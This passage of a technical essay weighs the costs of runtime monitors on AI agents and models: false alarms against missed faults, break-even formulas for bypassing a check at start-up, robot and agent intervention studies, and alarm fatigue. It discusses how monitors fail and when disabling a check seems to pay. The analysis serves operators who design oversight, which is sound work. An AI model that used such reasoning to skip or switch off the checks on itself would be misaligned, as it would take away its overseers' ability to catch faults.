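### Measuring contamination and resets

Operators can measure both problems. To test for contamination, they can take recordings of fault-free operation, add a known fault from the first sample, and see whether the check detects it after the warm-up period. They can then repeat the test with faults starting at the 10th, 30th and 100th samples. The experiments by Leong, Li and Farran did not include such early faults. If a check catches the fault in 59 independent runs out of 59, its miss rate for that fault is below 5% with 95% confidence, but a subtler fault needs a separate test.

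To track erasure, the operator needs to log every reset of the sample count, the reason for it, and the number of samples that then went unchecked. If an agent takes 3,000 actions a week and skips the check for the first 30 after each reset, one reset a week leaves 1% of its actions unchecked. If the count resets with every task and each task takes 50 actions, 60% go unchecked, and if every task takes fewer than 30, the check never runs. An operator who finds in the log that the count resets with every task should carry the count and the baseline over from one task to the next before working on a better threshold.

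## What a false alarm costs compared with a missed fault

Two operators can agree on how often a check makes mistakes and still disagree about whether to skip it, because the mistakes have different consequences for each of them. A false alarm is the worse mistake for a program that recommends films, while a missed fault is worse for an agent that deletes files.

Every alarm threshold implies a price, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Stopping a model is cheaper on average than letting it continue when the probability of a fault is above

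*C*stop / (*C*stop + *C*miss)

where *C*stop is the cost of stopping a sound model and *C*miss the cost of letting a faulty one continue. The check with a prior described earlier raises an alarm at 50%, which is right only if the two costs are equal. If a missed fault costs nine times as much, the threshold falls to 10%. An operator who believes that 10% of new models are faulty has then reached the threshold before the first action, and has a reason to restrict the model from the start.

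### Measuring safety and lost work separately

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for checks on software that interprets images:

- **Safety gain** is how much safer the system is with the check than without it.
- **Residual hazard** is how much less safe the checked system is than one whose software makes no errors.
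- **Availability cost** is how much useful work the system loses because of the check.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unchecked system.

Suppose that one new model in ten is faulty in the agent example and that, as before, 10% of a faulty model's actions are harmful, compared with 1% of a sound model's. If the check is bypassed, a new model takes an average of 0.57 harmful actions in its first 30, and no sound models are stopped. Running the betting test from the first action prevents about 0.11 of these harmful actions, leaving 0.46, but stops about 1.5% of sound models during the same period. Nearly half of the original 0.57 comes from the occasional harmful actions of sound models, which the test hardly reduces.

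Guerin and colleagues show how much a monitor's measured benefits and drawbacks depend on what the evaluator counts. They simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stops the car when the camera image looks faulty or the detections are inconsistent. When they counted errors in pedestrian detection, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by 6.5%. When they counted accidents, it prevented only half of them and reduced driving time by 80%. The 80% is probably too high for a real car, because the simulation treated every emergency stop as the end of the trip.

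In another of their examples, a false alarm is itself dangerous. A drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor can reject a site. If the monitor rejects the only safe site, the drone shuts off its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

### When a bypass can pay for itself

Suppose the operator can run the betting test from the first action or start it after a bypass of 30 actions. With the bypass, a faulty model takes three more harmful actions on average before the alarm. If one model in ten is faulty, the bypass adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 harmful actions per start-up. Testing from the start adds at most 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 false stops per start-up, because nine models in ten are sound and the test stops at most 5% of them. Dividing 0.3 by 0.045 gives 6.7, so the bypass can be worthwhile only if a false stop is worse than about seven harmful actions.

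For a fault probability π, a harm rate *h* in faulty models, a bypass of *b* actions and a false-alarm limit α, the break-even cost of a false stop, measured in harmful actions, is

π*hb* / ((1 − π)α)

The table gives this cost for a harm rate of 10% and a false-alarm limit of 5%.

| Share of models faulty at start-up | Bypass of 10 actions | 30 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7 | 20 | 67 |
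| 10% | 2.2 | 6.7 | 22 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The fault probability matters most, but few operators know it, as the evidence on early faults showed. If it is 10%, the case for a 30-action bypass is weak unless false stops are very damaging. If it is 1%, the bypass can be worthwhile even if a false stop is less damaging than one harmful action.

The calculation assumes that all harmful actions are equally bad, that the response to an alarm ends the harm, and that the operator knows both harm rates. A check that needs a learned baseline may do much worse at first. If it stops nearly every sound model, as Singh's results with small batches suggest for a badly chosen statistic, then at a 10% fault probability the check is worth running only if a false alarm is less than a third as bad as one harmful action.

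For the betting test, though, the calculation is biased toward the bypass because it counts every false stop against early testing and none against the test that starts at action 31. A sound agent that runs for thousands of actions has about the same 2.3% chance of a false stop with either starting point, so the bypass mostly postpones false stops. It would need another benefit, such as a better baseline, to justify the extra harm.

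### The four designs compared

The next table combines the error rates from the earlier sections with the number of harmful actions that a faulty model completes in its first 30 actions. In the restricted design, a person reviews 61 actions, and the model is released if at most two are harmful. The error rates for this design are for the end of that trial, while the other error rates are for the first 30 actions.

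| Design | Harmful actions by a faulty model in its first 30 | Faulty models missed | Sound models stopped or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check for 30 actions | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Review 61 actions | 0, if the reviewer notices all harm | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Betting test from the first action | 1.9 | 33% | 1.5% |
| Check with a 10% prior | 1.6 | 22% | 4.5% |

When one model in ten is faulty, the check with a prior prevents slightly more harm than the betting test but also stops more sound models. Over the first 30 actions, the check with a prior is the better choice if a false stop is less serious than about one harmful action.

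Review prevents the most harm but takes the most work. Compared with the betting test, 61 reviews prevent about 0.8 harmful actions per start-up, including those that sound models occasionally take. Review is worthwhile if preventing one harmful action is worth about 76 reviews, or a little over an hour of work at a minute each. That is a small amount of work for an agent that can delete a database, but a lot for one that drafts meeting notes.

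### What alarms cost on simulated robots

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured whether acting on an alarm saves anything. An ordinary log can't show this, because it contains only what happened after the response that somebody chose. They used simulated robot arms, each controlled by a trained model, and compared several responses from the same starting point:

1. Run the robot on a task and save the complete state of the robot and the simulator every 8 or 10 steps.
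2. Return to a saved state and continue from it several times. In some continuations, the robot simply carries on. In others, it first follows a fixed recovery routine, in which it pauses, releases any object it was gripping and backs away.
3. Compare how often each response leads to success and how long it takes.
4. Calculate from the logs what it would cost to stop and start the task again.

The 1,562 original runs, 262 of which had failed, yielded more than 128,000 continuations. A reset had a cost of 1, and a typical successful run 0.1.

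On one of the two robot models, 13.7% of runs failed. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress caught 87.9% of these failures, and each early stop saved about 0.09 resets' worth of time. Each false alarm cost about 1.24, for the reset and another attempt. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor would pay was therefore

(0.137/0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24 ≈ 1.0%

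The detector's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the operator would have done better to ignore it. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of successful runs.

Other monitors failed for different reasons. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested one that used the robot model's internal signals. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms on one set of runs, but the rate averaged 26.5% on new runs. Another monitor, which measured disagreement between repeated samples of the next movement, had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still had a positive estimated cost. When they chose the thresholds to minimise cost instead, five of eight set-ups raised no alarms on new runs, which amounts to permanently bypassing the check.

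This is good evidence against costly responses to failures that do little harm, but the costs are unusual because every failure was a robot running out of time, and nothing broke. Suppose each failure also did damage worth one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it. The same monitor would then be worth using at false-alarm rates up to about 11%, so it would be worth using at 7.25%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the costs themselves and tested no physical robots, so an operator should reuse their method with local costs.

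### Alarm fatigue

A false alarm can also make people respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. The best-known examples of this alarm fatigue come from hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day. Nurses with research training reviewed 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing.

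These figures show that false alarms are common, but not how much they slow people down. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a study in a children's hospital where nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond and fewer than 1% of alarms required action. The nurses may have been slow because they were tired of alarms, or because they correctly judged that most could wait.

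*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) compared response times at busier and quieter hours, using 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed a typical severe alarm within 11 seconds, and 128 additional alarms an hour lengthened this by one second. For less severe alarms, the typical time was 132 seconds, and about five additional alarms an hour added a second. Staff thus seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when there are more alarms overall. But the study could not separate true alarms from false ones, and all three departments were already noisy, so it provides little evidence of how people react to their first few false alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that how strongly alarm load is linked to fatigue is unknown.

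An operator can still estimate the harm that alarm fatigue might cause. Suppose a false alarm leads someone to turn the agent's check off until the next restart, 3,000 actions later. If one version in 100 becomes faulty at a random point in that time, the faulty version takes about 150 harmful actions before the restart. Turning the check off then leads to about 1.5 harmful actions on average. This is above the break-even point of 0.6 for a 30-action bypass when 1% of models are faulty at start-up. Fatigue alone could therefore justify the bypass, if the later check raises fewer false alarms.

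The burden of false alarms also depends on how many agents each person watches. With a 2.3% false-alarm rate and weekly restarts, one agent produces about one false alarm a year, which is unlikely to tire anybody. A person who watches 1,000 such agents gets about 23 a week.

### When an average cost misleads

The break-even rule uses the average cost of a harmful action, which can obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose the average is $100. Every harmful action might cost about $100, or one in 10,000 might cost a million dollars and the rest nothing. If the agent restarts weekly with a 30-action bypass, and one start-up in ten is faulty, the bypass adds about 16 harmful actions a year. The expected loss is about $1,600 a year in both cases. But in the second case, the company has about a 1 in 640 chance each year of losing a million dollars, which might bankrupt it.

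An operator in that position should first set a limit on the probability of such a loss, then compare the costs of the designs that meet it. When the harm is irreversible, it also matters more that the check acts in time than that it has a low false-alarm rate. Reviewing actions beforehand or withholding permission to delete can prevent the first harmful action, but the betting test always comes too late to do so.

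The operator can therefore compare the time lost to false alarms and missed faults for each kind of action. If undoing a bad edit takes one minute and investigating a false alarm takes 30, a false alarm takes as much time as 30 bad edits, and leaving edits unchecked for a while may be reasonable. If restoring a deleted file takes a full working day, a false alarm takes about a sixteenth as much time as a bad deletion, and skipping the check is hard to defend.

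### Cheaper responses to an alarm

Early alarms are easier to justify if they trigger a response less disruptive than a full stop. For example, the betting test could trigger human review when the gambler's wealth reaches 5 and stop the agent only at 20. In the first 30 actions, the lower threshold flags about 85% of faulty models, compared with 67% at the higher one, but it also flags 9.6% of sound models instead of 1.5%. With one faulty model in ten, 1,000 start-ups would lead to about 171 requests for review. If a person checks the next 20 actions after each request, that makes 3,420 actions to review, compared with up to 61,000 if a person reviews every new model's first 61 actions. The first harmful action would usually still happen, so this approach suits actions that people can undo.

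Operators can also slow the agent down after an alarm. As with a limited release, a faulty agent then does less harm while someone investigates, and a sound one keeps working.

The robot experiments give some support for less disruptive responses to alarms. Replacing the reset with the recovery routine reduced the added penalty of acting on alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13. However, for the better robot models, no monitor clearly did better than leaving them alone, partly because many failures could no longer be prevented. Of 66 failures on one model, only 14 had any saved point from which simply continuing had a good chance of success. Adding the recovery routine as an alternative raised that number to 34, but in some other conditions the routine made success less likely.

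Restarts do much less harm in software. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarts language-model agents when a run looks unpromising. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system reduced the text the agents had to process by 14.6% to 20.4%. The same rate was too high for the robots with resets. The difference is probably due to the fact that restarting a program wastes only computation.

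A response can also do harm even when it is easy to carry out. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that was good at predicting when language-model agents would fail. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last step or warned the agent. One agent's success rate on a set of difficult questions fell from 64% to 38.5% or lower, because the interruptions caused failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

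Intervention changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* is the share of those failures that it prevents, and *d* is the share of the other tasks that it causes to fail. If 10% of tasks fail without intervention, it helps only if *r* is more than nine times *d*. One agent failed about 90% of household tasks in a simulator, and intervention raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

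The best response can differ even between runs with the same risk. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed simulated household tasks from the same point, trying three responses, which were letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert and giving up. Among runs with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. A better risk estimate would not separate these runs. They then trained a controller on the results of these responses and tested it on 300 new tasks, with a stronger model in place of the expert. The controller handed over 35% of the tasks, and the agents succeeded in 45%. A rule based on predicted failure handed over 48%, and the agents succeeded in 37%.

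### Data that would settle the choice

An operator who can replay the agent's work in a test environment should compare the responses from the same saved states, as in the robot study. Where replay is impossible, Vasudev and colleagues suggest running a pilot of 50 tasks with and without intervention. Their own pilot correctly predicted a small gain on the household tasks. But the agent failed on 89% of those tasks, so a single run of the pilot had only five or six successes for estimating how often intervention turns a success into a failure. With a start-up check, failures are the rare outcome, so 50 tasks may include too few to estimate how many intervention would prevent.

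*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends allowing the same number of attempts when comparing different responses to an alarm. Otherwise, retrying may look like a good response only because the agent got a second chance.

The operator also needs to know the deployed check's false-alarm rate on new data, how much time staff lose to each false stop, and how bad each kind of harmful action would be, including in the worst plausible case. Rough figures may be enough. If a false stop is half as bad as a harmful action, the break-even table shows that testing is better than a 30-action bypass whether 1% or 10% of new models are faulty. If a false stop is twice as bad as a harmful action, the bypass can be better only when fewer than about 3% of new models are faulty, and the operator needs about 92 comparable releases without a fault at start-up to support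 that claim with 95% confidence.
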